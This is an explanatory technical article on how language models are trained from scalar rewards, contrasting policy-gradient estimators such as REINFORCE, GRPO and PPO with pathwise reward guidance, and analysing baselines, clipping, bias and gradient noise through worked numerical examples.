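# Gradient estimation from scalar rewards versus exact per-sample gradients in language model training

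## What can the gradient of a reward be taken with respect to?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or correct. Later stages, together called post-training, push the model towards responses that get a high score, called the reward, on some measure of quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these stages, describes two main sources of reward. Learned models of human preference score qualities such as clarity and tone, and automatic checks score the correctness of mathematics and code.

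Two families of methods raise a reward by following different gradients, though both can be called "the reward gradient". Policy gradient methods sample whole responses, score them, and use the scores to estimate how the network's weights should change. Guidance methods differentiate the reward with respect to a single response and change that response, leaving the weights fixed.

### Rollouts and expected reward

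A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x, it produces a response y one token at a time. At each position the network computes a hidden state, a vector that encodes the text so far. A final layer turns the hidden state into one number for each vocabulary entry (the logits), and the softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

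π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

These probabilities depend on the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, for which the usual symbol is θ.

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model for a prompt. (Lambert counts the prompt and the response together as the rollout, which changes nothing of substance.) The reward function r(x, y) assigns each rollout a number. Because the model samples its tokens, the same prompt can yield a good response on one attempt and a poor one on the next, so training aims at an average, the expected reward:

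J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

The expected reward is the average reward of the model's responses, weighted by their probability. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that solves a problem in 30 percent of its rollouts has an expected reward of 0.3 on that problem. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but this penalty does not affect the distinctions below.

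Practitioners estimate J(θ) by sampling a batch of rollouts and averaging their rewards. They can't compute it by listing every response, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ different responses of 100 tokens.

### Two gradients under one name

The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which the function increases fastest, so a small enough step in that direction increases the output. For neural networks, software computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the output through every layer.

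A gradient is well defined only when both the function and the inputs that may vary are specified, and the phrase "the reward gradient" specifies neither.

The gradient of a reward can mean the gradient of the expected reward J with respect to the weights, or the gradient of the reward r with respect to one response. The first has one entry per weight, and a step along it changes the model and therefore its responses to every later prompt. The second holds the prompt, the reward function and the weights fixed, and describes how the response's score would change if the response changed a little. Once a response exists, its reward is the same whichever model wrote it. Because the weights affect J only by setting how probable each response is, a derivative of r does not by itself give a derivative of J.

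A token cannot be "changed a little", because tokens are discrete and the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". Methods therefore differentiate with respect to continuous quantities associated with the tokens. One option is the embeddings, the vectors that a network looks up for its input tokens. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, write the reward as a function of these vectors, including vectors that match no real token, and assume that the function is differentiable.

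Other methods take the gradient with respect to the logits or hidden states that produced the response. Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, notes that the reward is piecewise constant in the logits. A small change in the logits usually leaves the chosen token, and therefore the reward, the same. The reward jumps only when another token's logit becomes the largest. The ordinary derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. These methods have to approximate a derivative through the token choice, and much of the technical work on reward gradients goes into choosing that approximation.

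### What different rewards return

A verifier is a program that checks a response and returns a score without a gradient. Lambert gives the example of a script that extracts the final answer to an arithmetic problem and compares it with the known value. Another example is a set of unit tests that run a generated function on inputs with known outputs. A pass commonly scores 1 and a failure 0, though some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed. The score applies to the whole response and doesn't show which line was wrong, and a string comparison is not differentiable.

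With a pass-or-fail verifier, every correct response to a prompt also gets the same reward, whether its reasoning was sound or lucky. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) treats this as a defect and gives a bonus to correct rollouts whose gradients, computed inside the language model, point the same way as those of an expert's worked solution. The method still trains on a scalar reward, because it uses these gradients to compute a number and does not differentiate the reward itself.

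A reward model is a neural network that scores a response. In the standard design that Lambert describes, it is a language model with an extra linear layer that converts the hidden state at the last token into a single score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt so that the preferred one scores higher. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *∇-Reasoner* that most reward models are differentiable by construction, so they provide gradients as well as values. For a response of 200 tokens, with 4,096 numbers in each embedding, backpropagation returns 819,200 derivatives, which give a direction of change for each token's embedding. These derivatives describe the slope of one learned scoring function, even where that function misjudges what people prefer, so they should not be read as 819,200 pieces of evidence about quality.

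Some developers use a prompted language model as a judge in place of a reward model. Like a verifier, a judge that writes its verdict as text returns a score but no usable gradient.

A critic, also known as a value function, is a network trained to predict the reward that an unfinished or finished response will receive. It can have the same architecture as a reward model. According to Lambert, the difference is that developers usually fit a critic to rollouts from the model being trained, so its targets shift as that model changes. They usually use the critic's prediction as a reference value to make policy gradients less noisy. A critic is also differentiable, so it can in principle provide a gradient when the underlying verifier gives only a score.

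Terminology varies between papers. The 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, used the word "verifiers" for networks trained to predict whether a solution is correct. Those networks have gradients, so they belong with the reward models.

### Where the gradient comes from and where the improvement goes

How a method obtains its gradient is one question, and where it stores the resulting improvement is another.

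*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys ways to estimate, from samples, the gradient of an average with respect to the parameters of the distribution that produces the samples. Two of them are relevant here. A score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, multiplies a rollout's reward by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. It needs only the value of the reward, so a verifier can provide it. A pathwise gradient differentiates the reward through the sampled output, which requires a differentiable reward and, for text, some way to pass the gradient through discrete tokens.

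A method can store the improvement in the model's weights, where it applies to every later prompt, or in the values used to generate one response, in which case the method must start over for the next prompt.

Methods exist for each pairing of these options. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy gradient algorithm used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, samples several responses to a prompt, compares their rewards with the group's average, and adjusts the weights. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) also adjusts the weights, but replaces the sampling of each token with a differentiable approximation, so that backpropagation runs from the reward model through the generated text into the language model. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentSeek, which keeps the weights fixed. The model writes an answer and grades it, and LatentSeek uses a score-function estimate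 built from that grade to update the hidden states behind the opening part of the answer before the model decodes again. ∇-Reasoner also keeps the weights fixed, but it backpropagates from a reward model to the logits of one response, with an added term that keeps the text probable under the language model.

| | Improvement stored in the weights | Improvement stored in one response |
|---|---|---|
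| **Score-function** (needs the reward's value) | GRPO | Li and colleagues' LatentSeek |
| **Pathwise** (needs the reward's gradient) | Nel's GRADE | Wang and colleagues' ∇-Reasoner |

LatentSeek moves hidden states along a gradient that passes only through the language model's final layer. The reward multiplies this gradient but is not differentiated.

Wang and colleagues compare ∇-Reasoner with GRPO, but the two methods are in different rows and different columns of the table. If one does better, the comparison can't show whether the cause is the richer signal from the reward model or the extra computation spent on each prompt. Comparing two methods in the same row or column, with the same reward, can separate these explanations.

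Much of the work on guidance concerns diffusion language models, which generate text by refining all positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In the common masked version, generation starts from a sequence of mask tokens. At each step the network outputs a probability distribution for every masked position, and the sampler fills in a few of them, for instance those with the most confident predictions. In the models that Tejaswi and colleagues study, a position stays fixed once it is filled. Since every masked position has a distribution at every step, a reward gradient can adjust the end of a response before the beginning has been filled in.

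VGAS, Kim's method, steers a frozen model of this kind by adding a correction to the logits of the masked positions. Kim computes the correction with a pathwise estimate when the reward is differentiable and a score-function estimate when it is not. The correction enters the sampler at the same place in both cases, so VGAS is the clearest example of how the choice of estimator can change without changing what the gradient is taken with respect to.

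The independence has a limit, because a verifier rules out the pathwise row unless someone trains a network to stand in for the verifier, whereas a reward model leaves all four cells open. An improvement can also move from one column to the other. Tejaswi and colleagues also generate responses under guidance and then train the weights to make those responses more likely.

### What "exact" means

Backpropagation through a reward model computes the exact derivative of the score with respect to the input embeddings, up to rounding error and with no sampling noise. This derivative is exact only for that network at that input. Training tries to increase the expected reward over real token sequences, and the derivative is not necessarily the gradient of that expected reward.

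The derivative of a reward with respect to a token's embedding can fail to predict the effect of replacing that token. Suppose there is one position and two possible tokens, A with embedding 0 and B with embedding 1, and the reward model scores an embedding e as e². The reward is then 0 for A and 1 for B. At A the exact derivative is 2 × 0 = 0, which suggests that no change would help, even though replacing A with B would raise the reward by 1. The derivative is correct, but it describes an infinitesimal change in the embedding, and replacing A with B changes the embedding by 1.

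Now suppose the language model chooses B with probability 0.1. The expected reward equals this probability, so its true slope with respect to the probability is 1. A common way to make the choice differentiable is to feed the reward model a soft token, a probability-weighted mixture of the token embeddings. Here the mixture is 0.1, and the exact slope of the score at that input is 0.2, which has the right sign but is five times too small.

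Tejaswi and colleagues name the two errors that arise in real systems. A soft token can lie far from the embedding of any real token, a distance they call the vocabulary error. Since a reward model is trained only on real tokens, its scores and gradients are less trustworthy far from those tokens. The main alternative to scoring the soft token, the straight-through estimator, evaluates the reward at a real token but differentiates as if the input had been the soft one. The gap between the two embeddings is the approximation error. Both errors vanish when the language model puts all its probability on one token, and they tend to grow as the probability spreads out. Some methods approximate further. Kim, following earlier work, replaces the derivative of the diffusion network with the identity, which avoids a backward pass through that network.

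The same reservation applies when the gradient continues into the weights. Nel states that GRADE's gradient is biased with respect to the true objective over discrete tokens, so it would be wrong even when averaged over infinitely many samples. A score-function estimate is unbiased. In the two-token case, it is 0 when the model samples A and 10 when it samples B. Neither value is the correct slope, but the model samples B one time in ten, so the estimates average to exactly 1, which is correct.

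## How does a policy gradient turn scalar rewards into a weight update?

Policy gradient training repeats one step many times. The trainer estimates ∇J(θ), the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a short way along it:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

The learning rate α sets the length of the step. The hard part is estimating the gradient, which must be done from sampled rollouts and their scores.

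### The score-function derivation

For a single prompt x, the expected reward is a sum over all responses y:

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the rewards pass through the differentiation unchanged:

∇J(θ) = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

Sampling can't estimate this sum as it stands. Sampling estimates averages, in which every term is multiplied by its own probability, and here that factor is missing. The chain rule supplies it. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, which rearranges to ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

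∇J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)]

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so N rollouts y₁, …, y_N are enough to estimate it:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ r(x, yᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

A policy gradient uses the score-function estimator. "Score" here is the statistical term for the vector ∇log π, not the reward. Backpropagation through the language model computes this vector exactly, as it does when ordinary training makes a given text more probable. A policy gradient computes it for the model's own rollouts and multiplies each rollout's contribution by its reward.

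The derivation never differentiates the reward r, so r can be a unit test's result or a person's rating. The same output can even get different ratings on different occasions, because the expectation can average over that variation too.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE and proved that the estimate is unbiased. His update for a weight is the product of a learning rate, the reward minus a reference value, and the derivative of the log-probability. If all weights share one learning rate α, the average update equals α∇J. A second theorem extends the result to episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, as when a language model writes a response token by token and receives a score for the finished text. Both theorems concern the average direction of an update,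 and Williams had no general proof that repeated updates converge. He reported that the method was usually very slow even when it worked.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the model gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A verifier accepts only the second, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the expected reward is 0.3. With so few answers, the exact gradient is easy to calculate and compare with the estimates.

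Take the gradient with respect to the three logits. Under the softmax function, the derivative of the sampled answer's log-probability is 1 − p for that answer's own logit and −p for each of the others, where p is the probability belonging to the logit in question. Averaging reward times score over the three answers gives, for each logit, p × (r − 0.3). The exact gradient is therefore

(0.5 × −0.3, 0.3 × 0.7, 0.2 × −0.3) = (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06)

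A step along this gradient raises the logit of the correct answer and lowers the other two. Training uses only one sampled answer at a time. The table lists what each answer would contribute if sampled, first with the raw reward and then with 0.3 subtracted from it.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Score (∇log π) | Estimate from raw reward | Estimate after subtracting 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
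| First (reward 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.15, 0.09, 0.06) |
| Second (reward 1) | 0.3 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (−0.35, 0.49, −0.14) |
| Third (reward 0) | 0.2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.15, 0.09, −0.24) |
| Weighted average | | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) | (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) |

The estimates in both columns average to the exact gradient, although no single row equals it. With the raw reward, seven samples in ten give an estimate of zero, and the other three overshoot the exact gradient.

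The total variance measures this scatter as the mean squared distance between a single-sample estimate and the exact gradient, which equals the mean squared length of the estimates minus the squared length of the exact gradient. The exact gradient has squared length 0.0702. With the raw reward, the only non-zero estimate has squared length 0.78 and occurs with probability 0.3, so the variance is 0.234 − 0.0702 = 0.164. After subtracting 0.3 from the reward, the mean squared length is 0.1494 and the variance falls to 0.079.

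### Why a baseline does not change the average

The number subtracted from the reward is the baseline b, and the remainder r − b is the advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Its contribution to the average is

E[b ∇log π] = b Σ π ∇log π = b Σ ∇π = b ∇(Σ π) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The bottom entry of the score column in the table shows this numerically.

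An unsuitable baseline can still add noise. In the example, a baseline of 1 gives a variance of 0.316, about twice the value with no baseline, although the average is still correct. The usual choice is the expected reward for the prompt. This only approximately minimises the variance, although Xu and Ding (2025) describe it as the minimising value in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. Williams notes that the minimising value is different and harder to estimate. For the three answers it is about 0.377, which gives a variance of 0.076, compared with 0.079 for the expected reward, so using the expected reward adds little variance.

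Baselines matter most when every reward is positive. Suppose a wrong answer earns 1 and a right one earns 2. Without a baseline, each update raises the probability of whichever answer was sampled, and the right answer's only advantage is that its gradient is multiplied by 2 instead of 1. Williams discusses this case for a single unit with two possible outputs. The unit's output probabilities drift like a biased random walk and can settle on the worse output. Subtracting a baseline between the two rewards makes every update favour the better output.

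### From logits to one change in the weights

A trainer can't adjust the three logits directly, because the network computes them from its weights. The chain rule connects the two:

∇J(θ) = Σ (∂J/∂zₖ) ∇zₖ(θ)

Here zₖ is the k-th logit. Backpropagation converts an estimate at the logits, such as (−0.35, 0.49, −0.14), into one number for each weight. All the randomness in the estimate comes from the choice of response. The conversion is exact, so an estimate that is unbiased at the logits stays unbiased at the weights.

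Different prompts produce different logits and responses of different lengths, but their gradients with respect to the weights always have the same shape, with one entry per weight. The trainer can therefore average them. The training objective is itself an average over prompts, so the gradient of the objective is the average of the prompts' gradients, and a batch of B prompts with one rollout each gives the update

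θ ← θ + α (1/B) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. Suppose that the estimates for one particular weight are 0.4 on the first prompt, −0.1 on the second and 0 on the third. Their average is 0.1, so the trainer raises the weight, although the second prompt alone would have lowered it. The update leaves no separate correction for any of the three prompts, only a new value of θ that the model then uses for all text.

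### How the algorithms form the advantage

The main policy gradient algorithms share this update and differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. Sampling several responses to the same prompt is easy in language model training, and two of the algorithms use the other responses as the baseline for each one.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) sets each rollout's baseline to the mean reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. This baseline doesn't depend on the rollout's own reward, so the proof above applies and the gradient estimate is unbiased.

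GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Including a rollout's own reward in the mean makes the baseline depend on the response, but this is harmless because it only rescales the advantages. Lambert shows that the difference from the group mean equals the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In a group of four, every advantage is three quarters of its leave-one-out value, which a larger learning rate would offset. Dividing by the standard deviation is less harmless, as discussed below.

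Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older and more general than GRPO. It trains a critic alongside the language model and uses the critic's prediction as the baseline. The critic is usually a second network as large as the language model. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the critic and the data needed to train it took 46 percent of the GPU memory for a model with 7 billion parameters. PPO uses the critic's output only as a number, so the update does not use the critic's derivative with respect to the response.

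The table applies these rules to four rollouts of one prompt, where only the second is correct. The PPO values are for a critic that predicts a reward of 0.3 throughout.

| Method | Reference value | Advantage of the correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Mean of the other three | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO without the division | Mean of all four | 0.75 | −0.25 |
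| GRPO | Mean of all four, then division by 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| PPO | Critic's prediction | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Two other designs avoid both the critic and the group average. ReMax generates one extra response by always choosing the most probable token and uses that response's reward as the baseline. The extra response does not depend on the sampled one, so the estimate remains unbiased. The noise reduction varies by prompt. In the three-answer example, the most probable answer is wrong, so the baseline is 0 and the variance stays at 0.164. Xu and Ding instead keep a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt, giving less weight to old results when the model has changed a lot. They use the estimate from before the current rollout, so the baseline does not depend on the response being scored.

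### One advantage for every token

The reward belongs to a whole response, but the model chooses tokens. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the contribution of one rollout is

A ∇log π(y | x) = A [∇log π(y₁ | x) + ∇log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

The same advantage multiplies every term. If a solution contains nine sound steps and then an arithmetic slip, the update makes the tokens of all ten steps less likely. The estimate is still unbiased. The sound steps also occur in successful rollouts, where the update makes them more likely, and over enough rollouts the average update for each token reflects its real effect on the reward. But a single rollout doesn't show which token mattered. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation in language models, describes this as GRPO's credit assignment problem. Williams had earlier attributed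 the slowness of the episodic version to the way it spreads "credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

PPO can give each token a different advantage because its critic makes a new prediction at each position. In Lambert's illustration, a response ends with a reward of 0.73, and the critic's predictions rise from 0.45 at the first token to 0.55 at the second and eventually to 0.73. The advantage, reward minus prediction, is then 0.28 for the first token, 0.18 for the second and 0 at the end. A common refinement, Generalized Advantage Estimation, can also credit a token with the change in the critic's prediction from that position to the next. This lowers the noise, but any errors in the critic's predictions for later positions enter the gradient. In one setting of the method, only the final reward counts and the estimate remains unbiased.

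### What PPO's clipping does

Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the weights are no longer those that produced the rollouts, and a plain average over the old samples no longer estimates the gradient for the new model. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. A token that has become 10 percent more likely since sampling has a ratio of 1.1 and counts 10 percent more. For each token PPO then maximises

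min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Clipping matters only after the first step, because on the first step every ratio equals 1. The gradient of ρA on that step is A∇π/π_old = A∇log π, which is the ordinary policy gradient.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the updates raise its probability until it passes 0.12, where the objective becomes flat and the token's gradient is zero. If its advantage is negative, the updates lower its probability, and the gradient is zero below 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes this cut-off one-sided. If updates from other tokens push the probability of a token with a positive advantage down to 0.07, the unclipped term applies and the token's gradient still acts to raise it.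 Updates from other tokens can also move a probability further after the token's own gradient reaches zero, so clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the probability changes.

GRPO uses the same clipped objective, though some recent versions make the clipping range asymmetric. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), which trains a model to write checkable logical arguments, sets the lower margin to 0.2 and the upper one to 0.28. This gives a token's probability more room to rise than to fall, which is meant to encourage exploration.

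A clipped token contributes nothing to the update. Lambert points out that such tokens can be rare but important steps in an argument, which the model at first gave a low probability. Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) therefore limits the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight, so every token keeps a gradient. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with a single length-adjusted ratio, so the correction and the reward both apply to the whole response.

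### Which choices add bias

The plain estimator with an independent baseline is correct on average. Several of the practical additions are not, and their effects differ in size.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of 16 rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1, 8 successes give a standard deviation of 0.5, so the division doubles the group's gradient. A single success gives a standard deviation of 0.242, so the division multiplies the gradient by 4.1. The division therefore scales up prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves about twice as much as prompts that it solves half the time. For any one of these prompts, the average direction of the update is still right, because the correct answers are fixed and the division affects only the scale. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Lambert describes, leaves the division out. This puts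 less emphasis on problems where only one rollout in many finds the answer, and the model may have the most to learn from those problems.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can reverse the direction of the update when outcomes are random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an event, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose an event occurs 70 percent of the time and a model sometimes predicts 0.8 and sometimes 0.9. The reward for predicting 0.9 is 0.118 higher than for 0.8 when the event occurs, but 0.693 lower when it does not. Its average reward is therefore lower by 0.3 × 0.693 − 0.7 × 0.118 = 0.125, so an unbiased gradient moves the model towards 0.8.

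However, all rollouts in a group face the same outcome, so GRPO divides the small reward differences in one kind of group by a small standard deviation and the large differences in the other kind by a large one, which makes them the same size. Because the event occurs more often than not, the bolder prediction now gets the higher advantage on average, and training pushes the model towards ever more extreme predictions.

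Bereket and Leskovec found this effect in two experiments. In a synthetic task with 20 categories of question, GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest available value when the true probability was below one half, and to the highest when it was above. They then trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.29 under GRPO, and 0.04 or less under PPO, leave-one-out, and GRPO without the division, which shows that the division caused the poor calibration. All four methods put 67 or 68 percent of predictions on the right side of 50 percent, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the fault.

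Length normalisation is another source of bias. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's sum over tokens by the number of tokens in that rollout, a factor absent from the derivation. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.5, each token gets a weight of −0.005 in a 100-token rollout but only −0.0005 in a 1,000-token one. The update therefore lowers token probabilities less when a wrong answer is long, and Bereket and Leskovec cite earlier work which found that this pushes models towards longer outputs. Lambert describes dividing instead by the number of tokens in the entire batch, which gives every token equal weight, or by a fixed maximum length. Dividing by a constant only rescales the gradient, as changing the learning rate would.

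Clipping is also biased, because it discards part of the gradient, but its effect on calibration seems small. In the synthetic task, Bereket and Leskovec took ten gradient steps per batch and reduced ε from 0.2 to 0.001, which clips far more tokens. The predictions were still almost as well calibrated as without clipping. The experiment measured only calibration on one simple task, so it does not show how clipping affects the rare reasoning steps that motivated CISPO.

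### What current reasoning models use

PPO was the standard method for training on human preferences when ChatGPT appeared. Since 2025, most published recipes for reasoning models have used GRPO, modified to remove some of the terms described above.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, traces the pattern to DeepSeek's report of January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format, and no worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a longer process. DeepSeek first trains a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, using supervised examples and then GRPO with reward models fitted to that domain. It then merges the experts by on-policy distillation, in which a single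 model writes responses and learns to match the experts' token probabilities. A reward model that is a neural network could supply a gradient, but GRPO uses only its score.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) documents a version of GRPO that avoids the length bias by giving every token equal weight. It also drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model, a choice the report describes as the common one in recent large open projects. Rollouts and weight updates run at the same time on separate processors, which makes the correction for outdated samples more important. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can also compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, so Mellum2's developers compare the two probabilities and discard tokens for which they differ too much.

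*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics problems, also starts from GRPO. Its developers subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is proportional to the leave-one-out advantage. They too removed the drift penalty, in their case because a second copy of the model didn't fit in their two GPUs' memory. Their reward is an accuracy score multiplied by a format score, so a correct answer in an unusable format earns nothing.

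These reports cover developers who publish their methods, so they don't show what other companies use. In the recipes described as using GRPO, each rollout gets one number as its reward, computed by either a rule or a neural network.

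## How noisy is the policy gradient, and what reduces the noise?

A policy gradient estimate is correct on average, but each update uses one finite batch of rollouts, so its estimate is noisy. In the measurements below, the noise is often larger than the true gradient itself.

### Why long responses give noisy estimates

Suppose a response has T tokens, each chosen independently to be A or B with probability 0.5. Each A adds 1 to the reward and each B subtracts 1. Each token has its own logit, and raising it makes A more likely. The score (∇log π) for a token is 0.5 if the model picks A and −0.5 if it picks B.

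The estimate for one logit is the score of that choice multiplied by the reward of the whole response:

sₜR = sₜrₜ + sₜ × (sum of the other T − 1 contributions)

The term sₜrₜ is 0.5 × 1 for A and −0.5 × −1 for B, so it always equals 0.5, the exact derivative. If the response had no other tokens, one rollout would be enough. The term for the other tokens averages to zero, because their contributions don't depend on this choice, but its variance is 0.25 × (T − 1). For a response of 101 tokens, the standard deviation is 5, ten times the derivative. Subtracting the expected reward as a baseline doesn't help, because the expected reward here is already zero.

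Averaging over N independent rollouts divides the variance by N and the standard deviation by √N. With 101-token rollouts, averaging over 100 of them reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 0.5, which is still as large as the derivative. Halving it again requires 400 rollouts in total. This example shows the trend but not how many rollouts a trainer needs, because all tokens in a real model share the same weights and their gradients can reinforce each other.

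If rewards arrived token by token, the trainer could leave earlier rewards out of each token's gradient, since the token can't have affected them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that this roughly halves the noise from the reward. It isn't possible when the only reward is a single score at the end of the response, because there are no earlier rewards to leave out.

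A verifier's reward stays between 0 and 1, so its variance doesn't grow with the response length T. The total variance of the gradient estimate therefore grows in proportion to T instead of T². He, Luo and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule in *VL Norm* by assuming that every token adds the same variance and that tokens are uncorrelated. To check it, they sampled 128 responses to one maths question from Qwen2.5-7B and computed each response's gradient for some of the weights in the last layer. The squared distance from the mean gradient rose roughly in proportion to length.

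However, a response's length does not reliably predict its noise. Li and colleagues define a response's energy as the sum of the squared lengths of its tokens' score vectors. Computing this exactly would take a backward pass for every token, so they approximate each token's share as 1 − 2p + Σq², where p is the probability of the sampled token and q ranges over the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. The average of this approximation over sampled tokens is 1 − Σq², which is 0.02 for a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, 0.5 for an even choice between two, and almost 1 for a flat distribution over 32,000 tokens. In their measurements, responses of equal length had widely different energies, and some long responses had less energy than shorter ones to the same prompt.

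He et al. use their length rule to reduce noise by weighting each response in inverse proportion to its length, with the weights scaled to a constant total. They added this weighting to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that weights all tokens equally, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model reached 86.6 percent accuracy after 375 steps instead of 1,000. They describe the weighting as unbiased, but the proof assumes that long and short responses have the same expected gradient. Within a group, the relative weights match those of standard GRPO, so the bias towards long wrong answers remains.

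### How much of an update is noise?

The length of the estimated gradient indirectly measures the noise. Its average squared value is the squared length of the true gradient plus the estimate's variance, and only the variance shrinks as the batch grows. If noise dominates, doubling the batch should therefore multiply the estimate's length by about 0.71.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test, run at Tencent. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and between 64 and 4,096 prompts per update. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, the gradient's length was proportional to the batch size raised to the power −0.468, close to the −0.5 expected for pure noise. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts reduced the length only to 0.823 of its previous value, so the true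 gradient had become a noticeable part of the measured gradient.

Those numbers give a rough estimate of the noise if we assume that the true gradient had the same length in all the runs. The factor of 0.823 then implies that the noise was about as large as the gradient at 4,096 prompts (32,768 responses), about 1.9 times as large at 8,192 responses, and about 7.6 times as large at 512 responses. The same assumption predicts an exponent of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured one.

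Updates this noisy still improve the model because averaging over successive small steps reduces the noise, as averaging over a larger batch does. When the Tencent team raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per update improved at nearly the same rate per training response. A larger batch made each update more accurate but left fewer updates for the same number of responses. Doubling the batch without raising the learning rate meant that the model needed 67 percent more responses to reach a target. Larger batches still cut training time by up to 29 percent, because hardware generates responses more efficiently when it generates many at once.

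The critical batch size, beyond which more averaging brings little benefit, depends on the learning rate as well as the gradient noise. *Two Clocks* (2026), a study of training with verifiable rewards, finds that it falls as the learning rate grows.

### Does the noise limit training?

In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li and colleagues describe training runs on long reasoning tasks that improve for hundreds of steps until the gradient's length suddenly surges and the model's scores collapse. They attribute the surge to variance and propose a baseline that reduces it. At each position in the text, this baseline is an average of the group's rewards, weighted by the energy each response has accumulated so far. If a correct response with a reward of 1 has an energy of 1, and a wrong response with a reward of 0 has an energy of 3, the baseline is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The wrong response, whose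 large gradient would add the most noise, then has an advantage of −0.25 instead of −0.5.

Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with 16 responses per prompt, each up to 8,192 tokens long. Its best AIME 2025 score during training was 30.3 percent with the new baseline and 25.3 percent with GRPO; AIME 2025 is a set of competition problems. In a separate test, groups of four responses did about as well as groups of 32 and used 66 percent fewer tokens.

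The improvement may not come from lower variance alone. The baseline for a response includes that response's own reward and energy. This is harmless with GRPO's plain average, but here it shrinks the advantages of high-energy responses more than the others, which biases the gradient. Li and colleagues regard the bias as negligible, but in a group of four, one response can account for much of the total energy.

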